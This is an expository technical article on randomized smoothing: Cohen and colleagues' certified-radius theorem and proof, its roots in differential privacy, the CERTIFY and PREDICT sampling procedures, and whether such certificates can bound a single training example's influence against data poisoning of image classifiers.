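# Randomized smoothing certificates and whether they can bound the influence of a single training example

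## Two ways to attack a classifier, and what a guarantee against them says

Randomized smoothing provides a provable guarantee for a classifier's prediction. It runs an ordinary trained model on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common class. The size of the majority determines a distance, and no change to the input smaller than that distance can alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the exact form of this guarantee for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues pointed out in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) that the same reasoning applies when the noise is added to the training data. This raised the possibility of proving a limit on how much any one training example can affect a model's predictions.

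### Classifiers and training as functions

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one label from a fixed set. For images, the input is a list of pixel brightness values and the labels are names such as "dog" and "fish". The training algorithm $A$ is also a function. It takes a dataset $D$ of $n$ examples, each an input paired with its label, and returns a classifier $A(D)$, whose prediction on $x$ is $A(D)(x)$. This prediction depends on both $x$ and $D$, so an attacker can try to change it by altering either one.

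A perturbation is a change $\delta$ that turns the input $x$ into $x+\delta$. Most smoothing papers measure its size by the $\ell_2$ distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. For images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Length is only a loose guide to visibility. Changing all 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224 colour image by one level is invisible but has a length of about 1.5.

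### Altering the input, altering the data

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described a simple attack on the input. The attacker finds which direction of change in each pixel would raise the model's error, then moves each pixel that way by the same tiny amount. They applied this to GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. A step of 0.007 per pixel, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label. They explained the effect using a linear model, which scores an input by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results. If there are $n$ numbers and the weights have average size $m$, moving each number by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. An image has so many pixels that an imperceptible $\epsilon$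 adds up to a large shift.

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard small example of an attack on the training data. The team took a network already trained on ImageNet, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer to tell dogs from fish using 900 images of each. Then they added one more training image. It looked like an ordinary member of one class and was correctly labeled, but inside the network it had nearly the same features as a chosen test photograph from the other class. After retraining, the network misclassified the chosen photograph. The team repeated this with 1,099 different target photographs, without altering any of them, and succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label.

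That result is less general than it looks, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit any single example exactly. When Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers of a smaller network, a single added image no longer turned the final decision boundary, and they needed about 50 images to reach success rates of up to 60%.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on the test input as evasion and attacks through the training examples as data poisoning. A backdoor attack combines the two: the attacker plants examples containing a chosen pattern in the training data, then puts the same pattern into a test input to trigger the wrong answer. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that, under stated conditions, a single poisoned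 example implants a working backdoor with high probability, even when the attacker has seen none of the other training data. Their proof does not address whether a filter for unusual data would catch the example.

Attackers can corrupt training data because developers gather much of it from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes outsiders who leave corrupted files on the web and wait for a scraper to collect them.

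### Why tested defences kept failing

An obvious defence against altered inputs is to train on them with the correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this on handwritten digits and cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%, measured against the same one-step attack they had trained on. According to *Position* (2025), attackers then moved on to multi-step attacks, defenders responded, and the cycle continued.

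Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how badly this kind of testing can mislead. They examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Most attacks search for a perturbation by following the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. Seven of the nine defences worked by making the gradient unreliable, for instance with a step that has no useful derivative or with added randomness. Damaging perturbations still existed, but the standard attacks could not find them. The researchers replaced the step with a smooth approximation, or averaged over the randomness. This broke six of the seven defences completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partly. NIST lists two similar studies, one that defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and another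 that circumvented 13 defences.

Athalye and colleagues describe the underlying problem as an asymmetry in which an attacker has to demonstrate only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none exists. A finite list of failed attacks cannot show this.

Research on backdoors has the same weakness. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images, and the newest of the five most popular test attacks dated from 2021. When the reviewers ran some of the defences on ImageNet, only one both stopped the attacks and kept the model usable.

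### What a certificate adds

A certificate is a proof that no alteration in a given set can change a particular prediction. It covers every attack limited to those alterations, including attacks nobody has invented yet. For test inputs, the set is usually a ball containing every $x+\delta$, where $x$ is the original input and $\delta$ is shorter than some radius $r$. The certified radius is the largest $r$ that the proof covers.

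A sound certification method never certifies a prediction that some alteration in the set could change. A complete method certifies every prediction that no alteration in the set could change, so its refusal proves that a damaging alteration exists. Cohen and colleagues note that exact methods, which are both sound and complete, had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 internal values, and even those networks needed a kind of training that limited what they could learn. Conservative methods are sound but incomplete. They scale further, but their refusal doesn't show whether the prediction is fragile or the proof technique is too weak. Randomized smoothing is a conservative method. It also estimates its majorities by sampling, so its certificates normally hold with a very high probability that the user sets rather than with certainty.

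A certificate also doesn't show that a prediction is correct. Rosenfeld (2020) stresses in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that the certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same under attack, so a certified prediction that is wrong would have been wrong without the attacker too. A classifier that labels every input "fish" has a perfect certificate at every input. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and with a certificate of at least a given radius.

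Certified methods are not a general solution, despite their guarantee. NIST lists randomized smoothing, adversarial training and formal verification as the three classes of defence against evasion that have remained effective, but notes that all three reduce accuracy or take more computing time. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that certified radii are typically smaller than perturbations a person would fail to notice.

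### The influence of one training example

Two datasets $D$ and $D'$ are neighbouring if they differ in one example. The single-point influence of that example at a test input $x$ is the difference between the outputs at $x$ of a model trained on $D$ and a model trained on $D'$ with the same procedure. The standard way to measure it is to retrain without the example and compare the results.

However, the starting weights and the order of the examples vary randomly from run to run, so two runs on identical data can disagree about $x$, and a single retraining cannot separate the example's effect from that of the random seed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore treats a dataset as determining a probability distribution over trained models, and an example's influence as a change in that distribution. *f-INE* (2025) measures influence by how easily one could tell, from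 the outcome of training, whether the example had been in the data.

Even with the randomness handled, "influence" can refer to any of three quantities:

- Whether the label flips. Write $p_c(D)$ for the vote share of class $c$, the probability that a model trained on $D$ gives $x$ the label $c$. The label here is the class with the largest vote share, and it either changes between $D$ and $D'$ or stays put.
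- How far the vote share moves, $|p_c(D) - p_c(D')|$. This differs from the confidence score that one trained network reports, which can be 99% in a run that most other runs would contradict.
- How far the weights move, $\|\theta - \theta'\|_2$, where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the lists of numbers that define the two trained models, with the same random seed for both.

A bound on the vote share can also guarantee the label. With two classes and a vote share of 0.90, the label can change only if the share falls by at least 0.40, so a proof that one example can move the share by at most 0.05 guarantees that the label stays the same. A guarantee on the label doesn't show that the vote share is stable, because the share can fall from 0.90 to 0.51 without changing the label. A bound on the weights is the hardest to obtain and interpret. Using it to limit changes in predictions requires knowing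 how sharply the model's output responds to its weights, and in a deep network small weight changes can change the output a lot. Large weight changes can also be harmless. For example, swapping two internal units along with all their connections changes many weights but no predictions.

The dog-and-fish experiment shows that these measures can differ widely. On average, the added image rotated the final decision boundary by 23 degrees, a large change in the weights. It also made the classifier switch its label for the target, with near-total confidence in the new label. But accuracy over the whole test set fell by an average of only 0.2%, from 99.5%.

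### Adding, removing and replacing

Two datasets can differ in one example because someone added, removed or replaced it. An attacker who posts a file online for a crawler to collect adds an example, while a person who asks what would have happened without their data is asking about removal. An attacker who edits a record already in the collection replaces an example. Replacement is the strongest of these changes because it amounts to a removal followed by an addition. If neither step alone can move a vote share by more than $\beta$, replacement can move it by at most $2\beta$.

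The same doubling appears in differential privacy, a guarantee that the distribution of a randomized algorithm's output barely changes between neighbouring datasets. In symbols, every set $S$ of possible outcomes must satisfy

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta,$$

where smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean a stronger guarantee ($\delta$ here is a small probability and has nothing to do with the perturbation above). Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, restate the standard result that a guarantee of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ for addition and removal implies one of $2\varepsilon$ and $(1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta$ for replacement. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the permitted ratio of probabilities rises from 2.7 to 7.4. An analysis made directly for replacement can do somewhat better, but the gap is real. When the team swapped one record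 for a specially made one and tried to detect the swap from the trained model, they could do so more reliably than the add-or-remove figure allows. Most software libraries report that figure, so a reader worried about replacement should check which relation a published $\varepsilon$ assumes.

What counts as "one example" is also a choice. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out that one person may contribute many records, and protecting that person then means treating all of their records as a single unit. The more records a person contributes, the weaker a guarantee about one record is against them.

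### One prediction or the average

Before 2020, certified defences against poisoning mostly bounded performance over the whole test distribution. For example, *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) derives an approximate upper bound on the average test loss that an attacker can cause by adding a given fraction of poisoned points. The bound relies on the training loss approximating the test loss reasonably well, and on the defence not discarding important clean data.

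A bound on average accuracy gives an individual little protection. If a proof limits the loss of accuracy to 1% on 10,000 test inputs, the attacker may still spoil 100 of them and may be free to choose which. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that decisions about a loan or parole need a pointwise guarantee, which covers the particular prediction. The dog-and-fish attack supports their argument, since monitoring only average accuracy would hardly have revealed it. However, a pointwise guarantee does not bound accuracy in general.

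### From a small change to an arbitrary one

A test-time certificate bounds the effect of a small change to one input. Every pixel may change, but the total change must stay within the radius. In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the attacker may give one training example any content and any label, while the other $n-1$ examples stay unchanged. The natural distance between datasets is therefore the number of examples that differ, and a certified radius of 1 means that no change to a single example can alter the prediction. Can the reasoning behind the test-time certificate provide this guarantee for models that people would want to use?

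The test-time reasoning relies on the normal distribution function $\Phi(t)$, which gives the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is at most $t$. Its inverse $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ gives the value of $t$ for which that probability is $p$. Half of all draws fall below the mean, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$. Similarly, $\Phi^{-1}(0.841) \approx 1$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$.

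Suppose Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to many copies of a point near a straight boundary. If 84.1% of the noisy copies land on the point's own side, the point is $\sigma$ from the boundary, and if 99% do, it is $2.33\sigma$ away. The distance grows without limit as the share approaches 100%, but it grows slowly. At 99.9%, it is only $3.09\sigma$.

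## The Gaussian smoothing theorem and its proof

Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed prediction cannot change within the distance computed for a straight boundary, whatever the shape of the actual boundary. This is because, among all classifiers with a given vote share at $x$, one with a straight boundary loses votes fastest when the input moves. The guarantee therefore covers neural networks, even though their boundaries are not straight and nobody can map them in a space with 150,528 dimensions.

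### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let $f$ be the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \Pr[f(x+\eta) = c], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ is a list of independent Gaussian draws, one for each number in the input, all with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The "arg max" picks the class $c$ with the largest probability, so $g$ returns the class with the largest vote share. The user chooses $\sigma$ and keeps it the same for every input.

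The inputs that $f$ labels "dog" form a region, and the noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud centred on $x$. The vote share of "dog" is the fraction of the cloud that lies in the dog region. When $x$ moves, the cloud moves with it while the regions stay in place. A tiny movement of $x$ across a boundary can change the label $f(x)$, but it changes the vote share only slightly when the cloud is wide.

Write $c_A$ for the top class at $x$, $p_A$ for its vote share and $p_B$ for the share of the runner-up. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues guarantees that $g(x+\delta) = c_A$ for every perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where

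$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, we have $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) \approx -2.33$, so $R \approx 0.25 \times 4.65 \approx 1.16$. No perturbation shorter than 1.16 can change the smoothed classifier's prediction at this input.

The radius depends on the runner-up's share as well as the leader's. With the same noise and $p_A = 0.6$, the radius is 0.13 if a single other class gets the remaining 40% of the votes, but 0.27 if the runner-up gets only 20%. The leader doesn't need an absolute majority, since shares of 0.4 and 0.2 still give a radius of 0.15. The theorem also holds with a lower bound in place of $p_A$ and an upper bound in place of $p_B$, which is essential in practice because sampling yields only bounds.

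The guarantee covers $g$, not the base classifier $f$. A tiny perturbation of $x$ may still change the label $f$ assigns, so a developer who wants the protection has to use the majority vote as the prediction.

For fixed class probabilities, the radius $R$ is proportional to $\sigma$, but more noise usually lowers $p_A$, which reduces $R$. For a linear classifier with two classes, these effects cancel exactly, and $R$ equals the true distance to the decision boundary for every $\sigma$. Smoothing also leaves such a classifier's predictions unchanged.

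The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula either. A perturbation of fixed length matters less on a larger image, but the radius can grow with resolution. Cohen and colleagues show this by doubling the height and width of an image and averaging each block of four pixels before classifying. Averaging four independent draws halves the standard deviation of the noise, so the classifier tolerates twice the noise with the same votes, and its radius doubles. Changing every pixel by a fixed amount also produces a perturbation twice as long on the larger image, so the doubled radius only offsets that increase.

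### The proof for two classes

Suppose there are only two classes, A and B, and $f$ assigns A to a share $p > \tfrac12$ of the noisy copies of $x$. An attacker shifts the input by $\delta$. The noisy copies of the original input follow the distribution $X = \mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2 I)$, and those of the shifted input follow $Y = \mathcal{N}(x+\delta, \sigma^2 I)$. The smoothed classifier still returns A if $f$ assigns A to more than half of the copies drawn from $Y$.

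The proof may use only one fact about $f$, which is that it answers A on a share $p$ of $X$. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the worst case among all base classifiers with this property, the one that answers A on the smallest share of $Y$. If even that classifier answers A on more than half of $Y$, then so does $f$.

Choosing a base classifier amounts to choosing the region where it answers A. The region must contain a fraction $p$ of the cloud $X$ and should contain as little as possible of the cloud $Y$. The useful quantity at each point $z$ is the likelihood ratio, the density of $Y$ divided by the density of $X$:

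$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)} = \exp\left(\frac{\delta^{T}(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A point where the ratio is small adds much more to the share under $X$ than to the share under $Y$. The worst region $S$ should therefore consist of all points whose ratio is at most some threshold $t$, with $t$ chosen so that the share of $S$ under $X$ is exactly $p$.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933, confirms that no region does worse. Let $T$ be any other region containing at least $p$ of $X$. To get from $S$ to $T$, remove the points that are only in $S$ and add the points that are only in $T$. The added points hold at least as much of $X$ as the removed ones, since otherwise $T$ would fall short of $p$. Every added point has a ratio above $t$, so together they hold at least $t$ times as much of $Y$ as of $X$. Every removed point has a ratio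 of at most $t$, so together they hold at most $t$ times as much of $Y$ as of $X$. In symbols,

$$\Pr[Y \in T] - \Pr[Y \in S] \ \ge\ t\left(\Pr[X \in T] - \Pr[X \in S]\right) \ \ge\ 0.$$

The swap never lowers the share under $Y$, so $S$ is the worst case. The same argument covers a base classifier that answers at random at some points, since those points can be treated as belonging partly to the region.

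The ratio depends on $z$ only through $\delta^T(z-x)$, which measures how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$, and it rises with that distance. So $S$ contains every point up to a certain distance in that direction and none beyond it. Its boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to $\delta$, which makes the worst-case classifier linear. For $S$ to contain a fraction $p$ of $X$, the hyperplane must lie at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$.

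The attacker's shift moves the centre of the cloud straight towards this surface and leaves a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2$. Measured in standard deviations, that distance gives the smallest vote share that A can have after the shift:

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The share exceeds one half exactly when the expression inside the outer brackets is positive, that is, when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. This is Theorem 1 for two classes, because $p_B = 1-p$ and $\Phi^{-1}(1-p) = -\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the guaranteed share falls as follows:

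| Length of the shift | Smallest possible vote share of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 25% |

With more than two classes, the worst case has two flat boundaries. One bounds the leader's region, at the end of the cloud that the shift moves away from, and the other bounds the rival's region, at the opposite end. As the input moves, the leader's share can fall to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$ while the rival's share rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. The shares are equal when $\|\delta\|_2 = R$. The formula for $R$ has a factor of one half because both shares change.

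### The best test for a shift

Neyman and Pearson studied how to decide whether a single sample came from $X$ or $Y$. They sought the rule that detects $Y$ as often as possible while raising a false alarm on $X$ at most, say, 1% of the time. The best rule reports $Y$ wherever the likelihood ratio of $Y$ to $X$ is high. The worst-case classifier in the table is this rule, with "B" as the alarm. It returns B on 1% of the original cloud and on as much of the shifted cloud as is possible at that false-alarm rate.

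Any base classifier can serve as a test of whether someone has shifted the input, so a shift can't change its votes by more than it would change the results of the best possible test. Smoothing can protect even a network that nobody understands, because the noise makes the original and shifted inputs hard to tell apart. No processing of the noisy input, however complicated, can make them easier to distinguish.

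For a 224-by-224 colour image and $\sigma = 0.5$, a typical noise vector has a length of about $0.5 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 194$, while the radius in the example is 1.16. But only the component of the noise along $\delta$ helps to hide the shift, and that component has a standard deviation of 0.5.

### Why vote shares alone can't certify more

Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues shows that the radius is tight. Assume $p_A + p_B \le 1$, which always holds for true vote shares. Then for every perturbation $\delta$ longer than $R$, there is a base classifier that has exactly these vote shares at $x$ and whose smoothed version gives a different answer at $x+\delta$. The proof reuses the worst-case classifier from Theorem 1, whose leader and rival have equal vote shares after a shift of length $R$ along $\delta$. The rival wins at any longer shift in that direction.

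The perturbations that are harmless for every base classifier with shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ therefore form exactly the ball of radius $R$, apart from ties on its surface. A certificate based only on these two numbers would be wrong for some such classifier if it extended beyond the ball in any direction.

An attacker may still be unable to change a particular network's prediction just outside the ball. The classifier in Theorem 2 is chosen for a specific $\delta$, and its flat boundary differs for each direction. A real network is only one of the many functions with the same vote shares. Suppose $f$ answers A inside a flat slab centred on $x$ and B on both sides of it. For a vote share of 0.99 with $\sigma = 0.5$, each face of the slab must be 1.29 from $x$. The theorem certifies a radius of 1.16, but the smoothed prediction changes at about 1.29 when the input moves straight towards a face,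 and never changes when it moves parallel to the faces.

Additional information about $f$ could close this gap. In the slab example, the vote share peaks at $x$, so a small movement in any direction leaves it almost unchanged. If the classifier had a single flat boundary instead, the vote share would fall immediately as the input moved towards that boundary. Measuring the slope of the vote share at $x$ could therefore rule out the single boundary and allow a larger certified radius. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes this idea. Its certified set contains the perturbations that are harmless for every smoothed classifier matching all the measured properties. Measuring more properties enlarges this set because fewer classifiers match them all.

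*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives upper limits on how much the slope can help and shows that some classifiers reach them. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues are more optimistic in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022). They attribute the known limitations of smoothing to certificates that use too little information and don't capture how the decision boundary curves near $x$. They show that, in theory, collecting more information during certification overcomes the problem without reducing accuracy, because the classifier doesn't change, although each certificate takes more computation.

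### The origin in differential privacy

The first certificates of this kind came from research on privacy. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) introduced PixelDP, a method that treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Differential privacy then prevents a small change to the image from moving the average class scores very far. Cohen and colleagues later introduced the name "randomized smoothing" because their analysis no longer used differential privacy.

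PixelDP adds noise either to the image or to the output of an early layer of the network. Any further processing preserves differential privacy, so the remaining layers need no analysis. This let Lecuyer and colleagues protect Inception-v3, a large network already trained on ImageNet. They trained a small network to reconstruct images despite the noise, placed it in front of Inception-v3, and then only had to fine-tune the combination.

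To derive their radius, write the privacy parameters as $\beta$ and $\gamma$, since $\delta$ already denotes the perturbation. If the noise provides $(\beta,\gamma)$ privacy for all shifts up to length $L$, the leader's share after the shift is at least $e^{-\beta}(p_A - \gamma)$, and the rival's is at most $e^{\beta}p_B + \gamma$. The leader stays ahead if

$$p_A > e^{2\beta}\,p_B + (1+e^{\beta})\,\gamma.$$

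For Gaussian noise, the standard formula from the privacy literature is $\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\gamma)}\;L/\beta$, valid for $\beta \le 1$. In the example with shares 0.99 and 0.01, the best choice is $\beta = 1$. The condition then allows $\gamma$ up to about 0.246. Solving the noise formula for $L$ gives a radius of 0.28, less than a quarter of the true radius of 1.16.

This analysis also limits the radius to about $0.57\sigma$, even if the leading class wins every vote, because $\beta$ can't go above 1. The exact radius has no upper limit.

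Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained a larger radius by measuring the difference between the two clouds with the Rényi divergence. This is a family of measures, one for each order $\alpha > 1$, that average the likelihood ratio raised to the power $\alpha$. Their argument has three steps. For two Gaussians whose centres lie $\|\delta\|_2$ apart, the divergence is $\alpha\|\delta\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Passing both clouds through a classifier can only reduce it. And the top class can change only if the divergence between the two sets of vote shares reaches a minimum that depends on $p_A$ and $p_B$. So a shift too short to produce that minimum is harmless. The resulting radius is

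$$L = \sup_{\alpha>1}\ \sigma\sqrt{-\frac{2}{\alpha}\ln\left(1 - p_A - p_B + 2\left(\tfrac12\left(p_A^{1-\alpha} + p_B^{1-\alpha}\right)\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\right)},$$

where "sup" means the largest value over all permitted $\alpha$. In the example, the best order is about 1.4.

| Analysis | How it compares the two clouds | Radius for $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$, $p_B = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
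| Lecuyer and colleagues | One privacy inequality | 0.28 |
| Li and colleagues | Rényi divergence | 0.95 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Likelihood ratio at every point | 1.16 |

All three rows use the same noise, network and votes and differ only in the proof, so a classifier certified to a radius of 0.28 in 2018 was already robust to 1.16.

The earlier radii are smaller because their proofs discard information about the shifted Gaussian. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) explains the loss for methods based on divergences. The attacker can only produce shifted copies of the original Gaussian, but such a method guards against every distribution within a certain divergence of it. Some of those distributions are more harmful than any shifted Gaussian, so the certified radius must be smaller. Lecuyer and colleagues' radius is even smaller because a single pair $(\beta,\gamma)$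 describes the difference between two Gaussians only roughly, and their formula overstates the noise needed for that pair.

The privacy bound is loose because it uses only one pair of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. For each value of $\beta$, the smallest $\gamma$ that satisfies the privacy inequality for two distributions is called the hockey-stick divergence. The full curve of these pairs contains the same information as the Neyman-Pearson argument, and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) notes that hockey-stick divergences can recover the optimal certificates.

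*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses a version of differential privacy that keeps the whole trade-off curve between false positives and false negatives in telling two inputs apart. It applies this to defences that process an input in several steps, where each step adds fresh Gaussian noise and may depend on the results of earlier steps. The certified radius equals that of a single step with a smaller $\sigma$, and is no smaller than if the steps had been fixed in advance. For example, two steps with noise $\sigma$ reveal as much about the input as one step with noise $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$.

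### The theorem as a limit on slope

A function is $K$-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance $r$ changes its output by at most $Kr$. In 2019 two groups independently showed that Theorem 1 follows from a property of this kind: Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, and Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*. Let $h$ be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let $\hat h(x)$ be its average over Gaussian noise around $x$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))$ is $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz:

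$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x+\delta)) - \Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))\right| \le \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

If $h$ is 1 where the base classifier predicts A and 0 elsewhere, then $\hat h$ is the vote share of A, and the inequality gives the shifted-vote formula as both a lower and an upper bound. Applying the lower bound to the leader and the upper bound to the runner-up gives Theorem 1.

Salman and colleagues prove the inequality by bounding how steeply $\hat h$ can rise at a point where it equals $p$. They show, again by a swapping argument, that it rises most steeply when $h$ jumps from 0 to 1 across a flat surface. Levine and colleagues instead replace $h(z)$ with a coin that lands on 1 with probability $h(z)$ and apply the Neyman-Pearson lemma to the coin. They needed the more general form because their $h$ scored how important each pixel was to a network's decision, rather than recording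 a vote. They wanted to certify that the most important pixels would remain so after a perturbation.

The transformation $\Phi^{-1}$ makes the bound strong. Salman and colleagues also limit the slope of $\hat h$ directly, to $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ everywhere, but the resulting radius can never exceed $0.63\sigma$, even for a unanimous vote. The transformed version is stronger because it uses the fact that a share near 0 or 1 changes slowly. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a shift of length 0.1 can lower a share of 50% by at most about 8 percentage points and a share of 99% by at most about 0.7.

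This form limits how much the vote share can change, as well as whether the label can change. A similar limit for training data would bound the influence of a single training example even at test inputs where the label would not change.

### What the proof needs

The proof doesn't require $x$ to be an image or $f$ to be a neural network. The base function only has to assign an answer, possibly at random, to each outcome of the noise. It can be discontinuous, enormous or impossible to analyse. The flat surface and the formula with $\Phi$ come from the noise being Gaussian, but the swapping argument works for any two distributions whose likelihood ratio can be computed.

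The two distributions have to overlap. If they didn't, a base function could answer A on every copy of the original and B on every copy of the altered version, so even a unanimous vote would certify nothing. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. An answer of A is an event, so no vote share can change by more than this distance. For two Gaussians, it is 0.38 when their centres are one standard deviation apart and 0.87 when they are three apart.

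The noisy object can therefore be a training set instead of an image. The base function trains a model on the noisy data and uses it to classify $x$. A certificate requires only a computable bound on how much changing one example can change the distribution of the noisy dataset, with no knowledge of how the training works.

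## Computing the certificate, and its limits in practice

The theorem requires the vote shares, which nobody can calculate exactly for a neural network. The only way to estimate them is to run the network on many noisy copies of the input and count the labels. Cohen and colleagues provide two sampling procedures that account for the estimation error. PREDICT returns the smoothed classifier's label, while CERTIFY returns a label and a radius. Both abstain when the votes are too close. The user sets $\alpha$, typically 0.001, to limit the probability of a wrong answer.

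### From votes to a radius

CERTIFY has four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label as a guess at the leading class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how many, $k$, receive that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound $\underline{p}$ on the label's vote share. The bound exceeds the true share with probability at most $\alpha$.
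4. If $\underline{p} > \tfrac12$, return the label and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs new copies because the label that won the first count may have won partly by luck, so reusing that count would overstate its share. If step 1 picks a label that isn't the leader, the procedure normally issues no certificate, because that label's true share is at most one half and its bound exceeds one half with probability at most $\alpha$.

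The bound in step 3 is the Clopper-Pearson bound (1934). It is the share at which $k$ or more votes would occur with probability $\alpha$. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the bound is 0.989, and the radius is less than 2% smaller than if the share were known to be 0.99. If 990 of 1,000 agree, the bound is 0.976, and for $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius falls from 1.16 to 0.99.

CERTIFY also assumes that all remaining votes go to a single other class. This simplifies the statistics but leaves some inputs uncertified that the theorem would cover. For example, if the top two classes have shares of 0.4 and 0.2, the theorem still guarantees a radius, but CERTIFY abstains because the top class has less than half the votes.

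Sampling limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If all $n$ copies agree, the bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the radius can't exceed $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. For $\alpha = 0.001$ this gives:

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on the vote share | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | $1.50\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | $2.46\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | $3.20\sigma$ |
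| 100,000 | 0.999931 | $3.81\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | $4.35\sigma$ |

A classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite true radius, but CERTIFY returns a radius of only $3.81\sigma$. Ten times as many samples would add only about $0.5\sigma$, so in practice a larger radius requires more noise.

PREDICT needs less computation because it only has to identify the most common label. It returns that label if fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the one between the top two labels with probability at most $\alpha$. If two labels share 100 votes and $\alpha = 0.001$, the leader needs at least 67. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 samples, each prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%.

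### Why the base classifier must train on noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier labels noisy images correctly. Ordinary training doesn't include such images, and at moderate noise levels they hardly overlap with natural photographs, so an ordinary network can't be expected to label them correctly. Cohen and colleagues therefore add fresh Gaussian noise to the training images, using the same $\sigma$ as in certification.

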